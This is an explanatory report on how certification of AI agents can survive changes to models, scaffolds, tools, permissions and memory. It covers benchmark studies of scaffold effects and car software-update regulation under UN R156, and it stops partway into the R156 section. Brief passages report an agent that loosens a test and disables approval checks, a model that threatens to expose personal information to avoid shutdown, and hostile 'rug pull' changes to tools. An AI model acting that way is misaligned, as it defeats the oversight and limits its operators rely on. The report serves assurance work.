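# Certifying AI agents whose scaffolds and tools change after approval

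## What is an AI agent made of, and what does a certificate say about it?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses the next action and a program around the model carries it out. Businesses use agents to write software, prepare loan applications and deal with customers. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a named thing met stated requirements at the time of the assessment. Cars and aircraft have long needed this kind of approval, and several bodies now offer or propose it for agents.

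Agents change much more often than they are assessed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) counted 494 releases of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in eighteen months. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires simulated attacks every quarter and a review of controls every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). An agent updated 1.5 to 18 times a week would go through about 20 to 230 releases between rounds of attacks.

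An imaginary retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, checks the courier's system to see whether the parcel arrived, and compares the case with the retailer's returns policy. It then pays the refund, refuses it, or hands the case to an employee. Four businesses are involved: an AI company that trained the model and runs it on its own servers, a software firm that built the agent, the retailer, and the courier. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the model provider, the provider of the finished system, and the deployer who uses it. Here, those are the AI company, the software firm and the retailer. The courier, as the supplier of a tool, fits none of these roles, and the Act leaves its dealings with the others mostly to contract.

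### The parts, and who can change them

| Part | In the refund agent, in January | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One version of a commercial language model | The model provider; the developer, by choosing another model |
| System prompt | The agent's role and tone, and the returns policy | The developer; the retailer |
| Control loop | Read the case, call a tool or answer, repeat | The developer |
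| Tools | Order look-up, the courier's parcel tracking, refund to the original card | The developer; the retailer; each tool's supplier |
| Permissions | Refunds up to €200 alone, larger ones with an employee's approval | The retailer, within what the developer allows |
| Memory | Notes on each open case, deleted when the case closes | The agent, by writing to it; the developer, by deciding what it keeps |
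| Computing budget | Twenty steps per case | The developer; the retailer; the model provider, through usage limits |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further or replaces it. Everything else in the table is part of the scaffold, which many authors call the harness, or connects to it. *SIA* (2026) makes the same distinction, though the system it describes updates both its own weights and its own scaffold. Weights and scaffold are also not fully independent. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that companies use particular harnesses in the later stages of training models, so new weights may work badly with an old scaffold even if nobody has changed the scaffold.

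The system prompt is the standing text that the program places before every exchange, but many of the agent's rules are outside it. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that each release of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest Claude Code request, the system prompt made up 13% of the characters and tool definitions made up 77%. One tool's description was longer than all the instruction text. Across the five agents, 29% of updates from one release to the next changed either the instructions or a tool definition.

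A control loop lets a model that only produces text take actions. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) runs one in six phases. The program first sets up the system prompt and the tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model, and reads the output to determine whether it is a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the program adds the tool's result to the conversation, checks whether the text is long enough to need compressing, and repeats the loop. The model works only from what this loop supplies, so if the developer changes how the program compresses old messages, the refund agent may decide a case without the customer's first description of the damage. Such changes can also arrive unannounced. Ben Sghaier and colleagues show a coding agent that updated itself mid-session without any action by the user.

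Tools are anything outside the model that the agent can call. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a supplier runs a "server" that offers one or more tools. In a sample of 515 published servers, *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that suppliers had later modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed identical calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days, and seven tools drifted from their first responses even though every server's recorded version stayed the same. The public MCP registry would not have helped detect these changes, because none of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, as *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a hostile change, in which a supplier alters a tool after a customer has vetted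 it and the tool keeps its access.

Permissions determine which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Gertler and colleagues distinguish them from sandboxing, which technically restricts the files, networks and processes the agent can reach. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete work it had no authority to delete, and an approval rule cannot stop a process that has already escaped its sandbox. They also distinguish permissions from instructions, which matters more for the retailer. The model will probably follow a line in the system prompt that reads "never refund more than €200", but a payment system that rejects any larger sum enforces the limit whatever the model does.

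Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one step, or one case, to the next. It changes more than any other part without anyone deciding to change it, because the agent writes to it during ordinary work. It is also hard to reset. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that memories and learned skills can preserve the influence of an update after its source is gone. According to *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), users of commercial products often can neither fully see nor fully control the memory system.

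The computing budget caps the steps, time and money an agent may use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists rate and cost limits among the features that a working harness adds to a bare one. Raising these limits can change what the agent is able to do, because with more steps it can retry a failed action, try a different route, or finish a plan that it would previously have had to abandon halfway.

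Some agents can edit most of their own components. Gertler and colleagues describe a coding agent that first loosens a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might pass as routine, but together they leave the agent with more authority and weaker checks than it had before.

### Three claims that a certificate can carry

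An assessor may certify that an agent can do a job, that it cannot do some dangerous thing, or that it behaves within limits. These claims need different evidence, and a single change to the agent can make one more likely to be true and another less likely, though people tend to use words like "safe" and "reliable" for all three.

For a configuration c, s(c) is the share of useful test tasks it completes, and d(c) is the share of dangerous tasks that a skilled and determined user could get it to complete. The first claim then has a form such as s(c) ≥ 0.90, and the second a form such as d(c) ≤ 0.05. Suppose an agent scores 0.93 and 0.03 in January, then 0.97 and 0.09 after an upgrade. The first claim now holds by a wider margin, but the second is false, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Repairing a company's software and breaking into it take largely the same skills, so an improvement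 in general ability will often raise both numbers.

A success is also stronger evidence than a failure, because one success shows that an agent can do a task, while a failure may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, providers must evaluate these models in ways that bring out their capabilities, including with tools and scaffolding attached. A finding that a model cannot mount a cyberattack is therefore only as reliable as the scaffold the testers gave it. Gertler and colleagues report that a different scaffold can multiply the same model's score several times over.

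An agent may also be unable to do something because its model lacks the skill or because the agent lacks the access. The refund agent cannot send money to a stranger's bank account, however skilled its model is, because it has no tool for making transfers.

The claim about limits concerns what an agent does with the abilities and access it has. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole scheme on this claim, defining reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended bounds. Under the proposal, a failure on a critical safety requirement blocks the assessment from being issued, however good the agent's average performance. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simulated company in which Anthropic's model Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information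 unless they cancelled the plan. They class this as a failure to respect limits, not a lack of capability.

A more capable model could make this last claim either more or less likely to hold. It may follow the returns policy more faithfully, or it may be better at finding readings of the policy that suit an insistent customer. Their other example is closer to the refund agent's work. Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. It sourced products competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Improved models and closer oversight brought much better results in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where the surroundings were different and, presumably, so were the people trying to persuade it. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that evidence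 of good behaviour with one group of users may not transfer to another.

### Approving a product, a design or an organisation

Certificates differ in what they apply to as well as in what they claim. EU product law offers manufacturers several assessment procedures, which Ireland's national standards body, the NSAI, sets out as modules A to H. Three of these modules show the difference clearly. Under module G, an independent body verifies every individual product. Under module B, it examines a design, or a specimen of it, and issues a certificate for the type; the manufacturer must then use another module to show that its products match that type. Under module H, the body assesses the manufacturer's quality system without examining a type.

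American aviation uses all three together. An aircraft design gets a type certificate. After an audit of its quality system, the manufacturer gets a production certificate, which allows it to build duplicates of the approved design (FAA, *Production Certificates*). Each aircraft then gets an airworthiness certificate, which the holder of a production certificate can obtain without further proof.

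For the refund agent, product approval would cover the agent as it runs at this one retailer. Hsu and colleagues similarly propose tying an assessment to a deployment, which they identify by its model and version, harness and policy settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and the time at which all these were in force. They reason that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

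Design approval would cover the software firm's agent as sold, and therefore the copy each shop installs. This works for aircraft because the copies are alike. Copies of an agent start out identical, but each shop then adds its own policy, tools and spending limits, so the approval would have to specify how much a copy may change and still count as the same design.

Process approval would cover how the firm prepares, tests and releases changes. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is an example. Hsu and colleagues object that such frameworks do not assess any particular deployed agent. The objection is fair, but this limitation is also why such an approval can remain valid after an update. A certificate for one exact configuration is the most informative of the three and the first to go out of date. AIUC-1 combines the approaches, with quarterly attacks on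 the agent and a yearly review of the company's operational, legal and technical controls. EU law treats a product as new once it has undergone a "substantial modification".

### The refund agent after January

In January an independent assessor tests the agent in the configuration shown in the table and certifies three things. The agent settles at least 95% of test cases correctly. It can send money only to the card that paid for the order. It also keeps to the returns policy and the €200 limit, even when testers posing as customers try to persuade it to break them. Six changes follow over the rest of the year.

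1. The developer rewords the system prompt. Where the agent used to ask for a photograph of damaged goods in every case, it now asks "where appropriate".
2. The retailer adds a payment tool that makes bank transfers, for customers whose cards have expired. The customer supplies the account number.
3. The courier alters its parcel-tracking tool. The tool used to return one of four status codes and now returns a free-text note from the driver as well. Its name and version number stay the same.
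4. The model provider swaps in a newer model under the old model's name.
5. The retailer raises the step budget from twenty steps per case to two hundred, because the agent kept running out on complicated orders.
6. The developer splits the agent into a team. One agent reads claims, another checks the evidence and a third pays, and all three write to a shared memory that persists after a case closes.

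The retailer makes only two of these changes itself, and it may never hear about the courier's or the model provider's. Hsu and colleagues warn of this situation, in which a bounded deployment becomes unbounded without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

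## How much does a new scaffold or tool change what an agent does?

The six changes to the refund agent matter to its certificate only as far as they change what the agent does. Researchers have mostly studied this by running one model in several scaffolds on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Their results range from no detectable difference in score to a difference of about 30 percentage points, partly because the studies compare different things.

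### Splitting a score into four parts

*MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of models and harnesses on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into four parts. For model m in scaffold h on run r, the score is

y(m,h,r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,r)

Here μ is the average score across all models and scaffolds. The model effect α is a model's average score across all scaffolds minus μ, and the scaffold effect β is a scaffold's average score across all models minus μ. The interaction γ is the remaining difference for a particular pair, which arises because some scaffolds suit some models better than others. The last term, ε, is noise, since the same pair can score differently when the test is run again.

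Suppose the software firm has tried two models in both its old scaffold and a new one, enough times to average out the noise.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 98% |
| Model B | 96% | 90% |

Across both models and both scaffolds, the agent settles an average of 94.5% of test cases correctly. The scaffold effects are +0.5 points for the old scaffold and −0.5 for the new one, so the switch lowers the average by only one point. But the interaction between model and scaffold is larger. It adds 2.5 points for model A in the new scaffold and model B in the old one, and subtracts 2.5 points for the other two combinations. The January certificate states that the agent will settle at least 95% of test cases correctly. With model B, the agent meets that threshold in the old scaffold but not in the new one, and with model A the reverse is true.

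If the model effect were the only large one, an assessor could test the weights once and let developers use any scaffold. If the scaffold effect were large, the firm could still measure how much the new scaffold changes the score on one model and apply the same correction to the others. Neither shortcut works if the interaction between model and scaffold is large, because results for other model-scaffold pairs no longer predict the result for this one. Noise sets the smallest change an assessor can detect, so an agent that scores 96% one month and 94% the next may not have changed.

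### Coding agents on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from software projects. An agent writes a fix for each, and the benchmark runs the project's tests to check it. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 134 public submissions without running any agents. Among models that appeared with two or more scaffolds, the median gap between a model's worst and best results was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, solved between 168 and 317 problems, a gap of 29.8 points.

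As a measure of noise, they used five cases in which the same scaffold and model appeared more than once. The median range in these cases was 5.4 points, about a third of the figure for scaffolds. The comparison is rough because a range over many entries tends to be wider than a range over two or three, even when the entries differ only by chance. The ratio may therefore overstate the effect of scaffolds. The differences between repeat submissions are also not all noise. Three entries under one scaffold's name, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 problems, a range of 23 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold had changed between submissions.

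In six of the nine cases where two scaffolds had each run the same two models, the gap between the scaffolds depended significantly on the model, an effect called interaction. The ranking of two scaffolds, Agentless and epam-ai-run, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with a total swing of 15.1 points. A formula with no interaction term fitted the results of 20 model-scaffold pairs almost perfectly (R² = 0.989), but this is weak evidence that interaction is small, because with ten scaffolds and seven models the formula had 16 adjustable numbers to fit those 20 results.

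The data are observational. Teams chose their own models and scaffolds, and some presumably worked harder than others. Fewer than half of the submissions named a single usable model, and the entries stop in 2025. Most of the comparisons are also between rival products, whereas a certificate has to remain valid from one release of the same product to the next, where the differences will usually be smaller.

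### Controlled comparisons

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions before running an experiment on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out.

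On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 14. A software fault caused some attempts by Anthropic's models to fail, and these figures count those attempts as wrong. Excluding them doubles Opus's gap on the harder questions to 28 points (84% against 56%), the study's headline result, and shrinks its gap on the easier questions from 13 points to 3. The fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, so the remaining attempts may not be representative.

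A bigger problem is that the ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and lacked their text editor. Those two scaffolds, which had identical tools, raised Opus's odds of success over ReAct by nearly the same amount (1.20 and 1.29 log-odds in Starace's regression), so the tools may account for much of the 28 points. The control loop can matter too. On the easier questions, Haiku got only 22.6% right in the plan-first scaffold, clearly less than in the three-role scaffold, which had the same tools. Starace also left every model's reasoning mode off, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that use it.

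The test closest to the refund agent's work is τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and the scorer checks the final state of a database. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in each of the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each combination covered 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so a difference of 0.267 is four tasks. The differences were not statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the noise is about as large as the spread in scores, so the results justify a larger test but not much more.

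In their other experiment, an agent had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and assembled the submission itself, and seven models submitted byte-identical data. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for the best agents. The researchers then handed those decisions to the models and compared each submission with the true records. Four models scored a perfect 1.0, one scored 0.4 and two scored zero.

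The effect of changing the model's weights therefore depends on which decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. A new model cannot get the payment details wrong if the refund agent's program looks up the original card and fills them in. If the model fills them in instead, every new model needs to be tested on that step.

### Agreement between scaffolds

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far two scaffolds agree on which models are better. Their main data are nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. With V for variance and n for the number of tasks, their measure of agreement is

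(V_model + V_model×task / n) ÷ (V_model + V_model×task / n + V_model×scaffold + V_residual / n)

A value near 1 means that changing the scaffold would barely change the ranking of models, and a value near 0 means that the ranking under one scaffold doesn't predict the ranking under another. As n grows, every term divided by n approaches zero, and the value then depends only on how large the variance between models is relative to the variance from their interaction with the scaffold.

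Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific computing. No benchmark had more than three scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the benchmarks is probably real.

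Hardy and colleagues then found that, with the same data, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models apart from their scaffolds. Adding tasks would barely improve the model rankings, because it does not reduce the interaction term. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise their reliability by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. An assessor who tests one configuration thoroughly can thus learn a lot about it and still know little about how its model would do with other scaffolds.

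### Cases where the scaffold hardly matters

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the evaluation organisation's own scaffolds with two commercial coding products. It measured time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time. Claude Code did not outperform METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex did not outperform them with GPT-5, although one of METR's scaffolds is a simple ReAct loop. The comparison covers only two models, and finding no advantage does not prove that the scaffolds are equal. Still, the result should surprise anyone who expects a vendor's own harness to add 15 points.

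Agents' Last Exam also suggests a modest effect. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses around one model, compared with 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which cites these figures, objects that such studies run each combination only once or twice, too few times to tell how much of the 4.9 points is noise.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) repeated its runs more often, testing five model families on 570 cases three times each in two harnesses. One harness was associated with the model's family, and the other was Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its family's harness than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The study found no clear difference for Claude, GPT or Qwen.

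But Qwen's results differed between the two harnesses on 134 of the 570 cases, or 23.5%. It solved 75 of them only in its own harness and 59 only in Inspect. Some of this is chance, since a case counted as solved when two of three attempts succeeded. Hardy and colleagues see a similar pattern in their data and estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they solve. After such a change, the refund agent could keep its 95% success rate but start failing a different group of customers, perhaps those with damaged goods.

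*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) suggests that even mature scaffolds, also called harnesses, are not interchangeable. On a set of difficult command-line tasks, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost to it in the other three configurable harnesses, in one case by 30 points. Part of the reason may be that companies train models in particular harnesses. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, models fine-tuned on recordings from one harness can lose up to 29 points in another, while base models vary far less.

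### One tool more or less

Whole scaffolds differ in dozens of ways, so experiments that add or remove a single tool are easier to interpret. *TopoBench* (2026) tested a model on 50 hard versions of a logic puzzle called Bridges. Without tools, the model solved 40%. With two tools, one for making a move and one for drawing the board, it solved only 26%, although the share of valid boards rose from 50% to 96%. The paper attributes the drop to the overhead of working through many turns, as the model made moves, backtracked, and filled its working text with old positions. Adding a tool that reported the puzzle's constraints as numbers brought the score to 42%, and the full set of tools brought it to 50%. The initial drop amounts to only seven puzzles, so its exact size is not very informative. But the results do suggest that more tools don't necessarily improve an agent, and that a tool's effect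 depends on which others are present.

The effect of a new scaffold or tool also depends on the model. *AgentVista* (2026) tested two models on difficult questions about images, giving them web search, image-manipulation tools, both, or neither.

| Tools | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | 13.40% |
| Search only | 26.32% | 13.40% |
| Image tools only | 20.10% | 17.22% |
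| Both | 27.27% | 17.70% |

Search added eight points to Gemini's score and none to Claude's, so a developer who had tested search on only one of these models would have misjudged its value for the other. The image tools helped Claude more than they helped Gemini.

Removing a tool can affect an agent's performance more than adding one. *SimuVerity* (2026) took ten engineering tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 did well on in Claude Code, and removed the tools it used to build and run simulation models. Scores fell on eight of the ten tasks, and scores also fell sharply when the researchers disabled only the ability to run a simulation. Some decline was likely even with the tools in place, because the researchers had picked tasks the agent was good at. The result is still relevant when a supplier withdraws a tool after approval, as suppliers of MCP servers often do.

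None of these experiments measures the main risk of the refund agent's new bank-transfer tool. The tool might hardly change the agent's task score, but the January certificate also stated that the agent could send money only to the card that paid for the order, and that became false when the retailer connected the tool. A reviewer can see this from a list of the tools and what each can do, without running a benchmark.

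### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffolds?

Scaffolds should plausibly matter less as models get stronger, because a weak model needs a scaffold to break up the work and catch its mistakes, while a strong one can do this for itself. Starace registered this prediction in advance, and the results went against it. On the easier GAIA questions, leaving out attempts that hit a software fault, the gap between scaffolds did fall as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, depended on its scaffold most.

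*Harness-Bench* (2026) is broader, with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. Whether models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses depended on how success was defined. With a success threshold of 0.8, they did vary less, and the correlation between average score and variation was −0.73. When success required full credit on a task, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten models.

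Scaffolds may matter less once a task becomes easy, which would explain both patterns. A model that gets nearly everything right has little to gain from a better scaffold, but it may need help again on harder work. Models would then still depend on scaffolds as they improve, mainly for tasks at the edge of what they can do. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, and Starace's tool problem also affects the hard questions. For now, an assessor has no good reason to relax the testing of scaffold changes just because the model is strong.

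### Safety scores

Task scores are only indirect evidence for the certificate's third claim, that the agent stays within its limits when people push it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which contain 2,617 questions in all, and analysed 60,112 answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

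The models answered in four ways. In the first, they replied directly. In the second, they worked in a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise. The fourth, called map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers.

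Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they replied directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with a critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct replies if the difference was within 2 percentage points, and both scaffolds passed that test. Map-reduce lowered the figure to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

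The averages combine models with very different results. The next table shows each model's share of safe answers without a scaffold and the change, in percentage points, with each scaffold. Gemini's row excludes sycophancy.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
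| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. The share of answers in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

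Scaffolds sometimes helped. The critic raised accuracy on common misconceptions from 83.5% to 87.6% and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1 points. Map-reduce improved results on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2's refusal rate for harmless requests, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The critic had mixed effects on the bias questions. When the passage did not contain enough information to answer, making "unknown" the right reply, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. When the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, because the extra scrutiny made models hold back when they should have answered. A refund agent with a similar critic might catch slightly more fraud but turn away many more honest customers.

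Map-reduce lowered scores partly because most questions were multiple choice and the sub-questions rarely included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models, Opus recovered 91% of its lost score, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. In a separate experiment, asking the same safety questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice raised scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two forms also used different scoring methods. A lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model itself has become less safe. But a deployed agent will still make worse decisions if its scaffold loses part of the question.

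A further experiment is relevant to the refund agent's first change, the reworded system prompt. It used 300 bias questions and 300 misconception questions for each of the six models and four conditions. In three of the conditions, the scaffold made the same four calls to the model, and the only difference was how strongly the instructions told it to look for problems. With minimal instructions, accuracy on the bias questions stayed within 4 points of the direct answers. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, it fell in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and by 22.0 for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on the misconception questions by up to 18.7 points. Gringras presents these results as descriptive, without the planned statistical tests, but they show that rewording a scaffold can change accuracy substantially even when its structure stays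 the same.

The study has important limits. Its scaffolds were simple, its tools could not reach the outside world, and models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. It measured what models said, but the refund agent takes actions. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus, one of the models tested. With Opus left out, the map-reduce effect was still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

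### From one agent to a team

The refund agent's last change split it into a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change with five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders who each wrote one part. Every member of a team used the same model. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

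In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which can kill if missed. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. They couldn't meet both goals, so they had to compromise, and teams of agents chose compromises that were worse for patients than those a single agent chose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

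In the second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17 points. The size of the gap on one task therefore did not predict its size on the other, even for the same model in the same team structure. In a third set of tests, the agents wrote consulting proposals. Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap there, and most other models showed smaller ones.

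Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team, but only 4 points more after controlling for these three behaviours. In the recommender task, the link was weaker and consistent only for Opus 4.7. This kind of analysis cannot prove the cause, but the explanation also fits the remedies that worked.

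Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent in the sepsis task. In the recommender task it brought them close, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. In the refund team, the agent that pays might assume that the agent checking evidence has already ruled out fraud, so the developer would do well to make one of them responsible for the whole decision.

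All the models came from one company. Because the two goals were impossible to meet together, a lower safety score means that the team balanced them differently, not that it broke a clear rule such as the €200 limit. These experiments did not test whether teams also break clear rules more often.

### Scores, rankings and safety results after a change

A certificate usually guarantees a score above some threshold, and this kind of result is fragile when the scaffold changes. Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined. Suppose the refund agent scored 97% in January, 2 points above its threshold of 95%. The two clear differences between harnesses in *From Evidence to Action* were 4.4 and 6.8 points, so a change of harness could easily push the score below the threshold. A January score of 99% would be only slightly safer,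 because its 4-point margin is still smaller than either difference.

Rankings sometimes hold up better than absolute scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the order of agents stayed stable while predictions of their absolute scores got worse. But *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark, as it did for Claude and GPT on the command-line tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 depending on the benchmark, which is consistent with both findings. A ranking helps a buyer more than an assessor, who has to decide whether an agent meets a requirement, not whether it beats another agent.

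Safety results are the hardest to carry over to a new scaffold, because the same change can make one model safer and another less safe. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, and a small comparison in the same study suggests that a configuration's description must specify more than the type of scaffold. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but 4 points with a map-reduce scaffold built with the commercial framework LangChain, in which each worker also saw the original question.

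## How does a car keep its approval when its software is updated?

Car makers have a version of the refund agent's problem. An authority approves a car's design before the maker can sell it, and the maker then keeps changing the software for years, often through over-the-air updates to cars already sold. Since January 2021, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or R156, has set out how a car can keep its approval through these changes. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that the EU, Japan, the UK and others apply.

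Most of these rules work through type approval, the car industry's version of the design approval that aircraft makers obtain. A single car needs many such approvals, including one for steering under UN Regulation No 79 and others for brakes, lights and noise. R156 regulates how the maker changes software that the other regulations already cover, so that a car "is and stays compliant" (Zastrow, 2021, *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*). It adds no requirements for how a car should steer or brake. Zastrow is a certification expert at the car maker Stellantis and chaired a technical committee of OICA, the international association of car makers.

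### Approving the process before the updates

A maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the procedures it uses to prepare, check and record updates. To get one, it submits documents describing the procedures and signs a declaration that they are in place and will be maintained. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, calls R156 "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* and says that its assessors examine the management system and interview the people involved.

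The certificate lasts for up to three years (paragraph 6.6). During that time the maker must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance, and the authority decides whether to carry out new checks (6.8).

The authority then tests a sample vehicle and approves the vehicle type's arrangements for receiving updates (5.1.1). If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state (7.2.2.1.1). It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish. The maker must show that it can inform the user beforehand of the update's purpose and any changes to the car's functions (7.2.2.2).

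A maker cannot get approval for a new vehicle type without satisfactory update procedures (5.3), but existing vehicle approvals remain valid when a SUMS certificate expires (paragraph 6.10). This presumably protects owners, whose cars would otherwise lose approval because the maker's certificate had expired. If the maker stops meeting the requirements, however, the authority can withdraw the vehicle type's approval under R156 (10.1).

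According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, R156 has applied to all new whole-vehicle approvals in the EU since July 2024, including those for small-series vehicles. Since 7 July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles of existing types if their makers send out updates after registration that affect type-approved characteristics.

### What the maker does for each update

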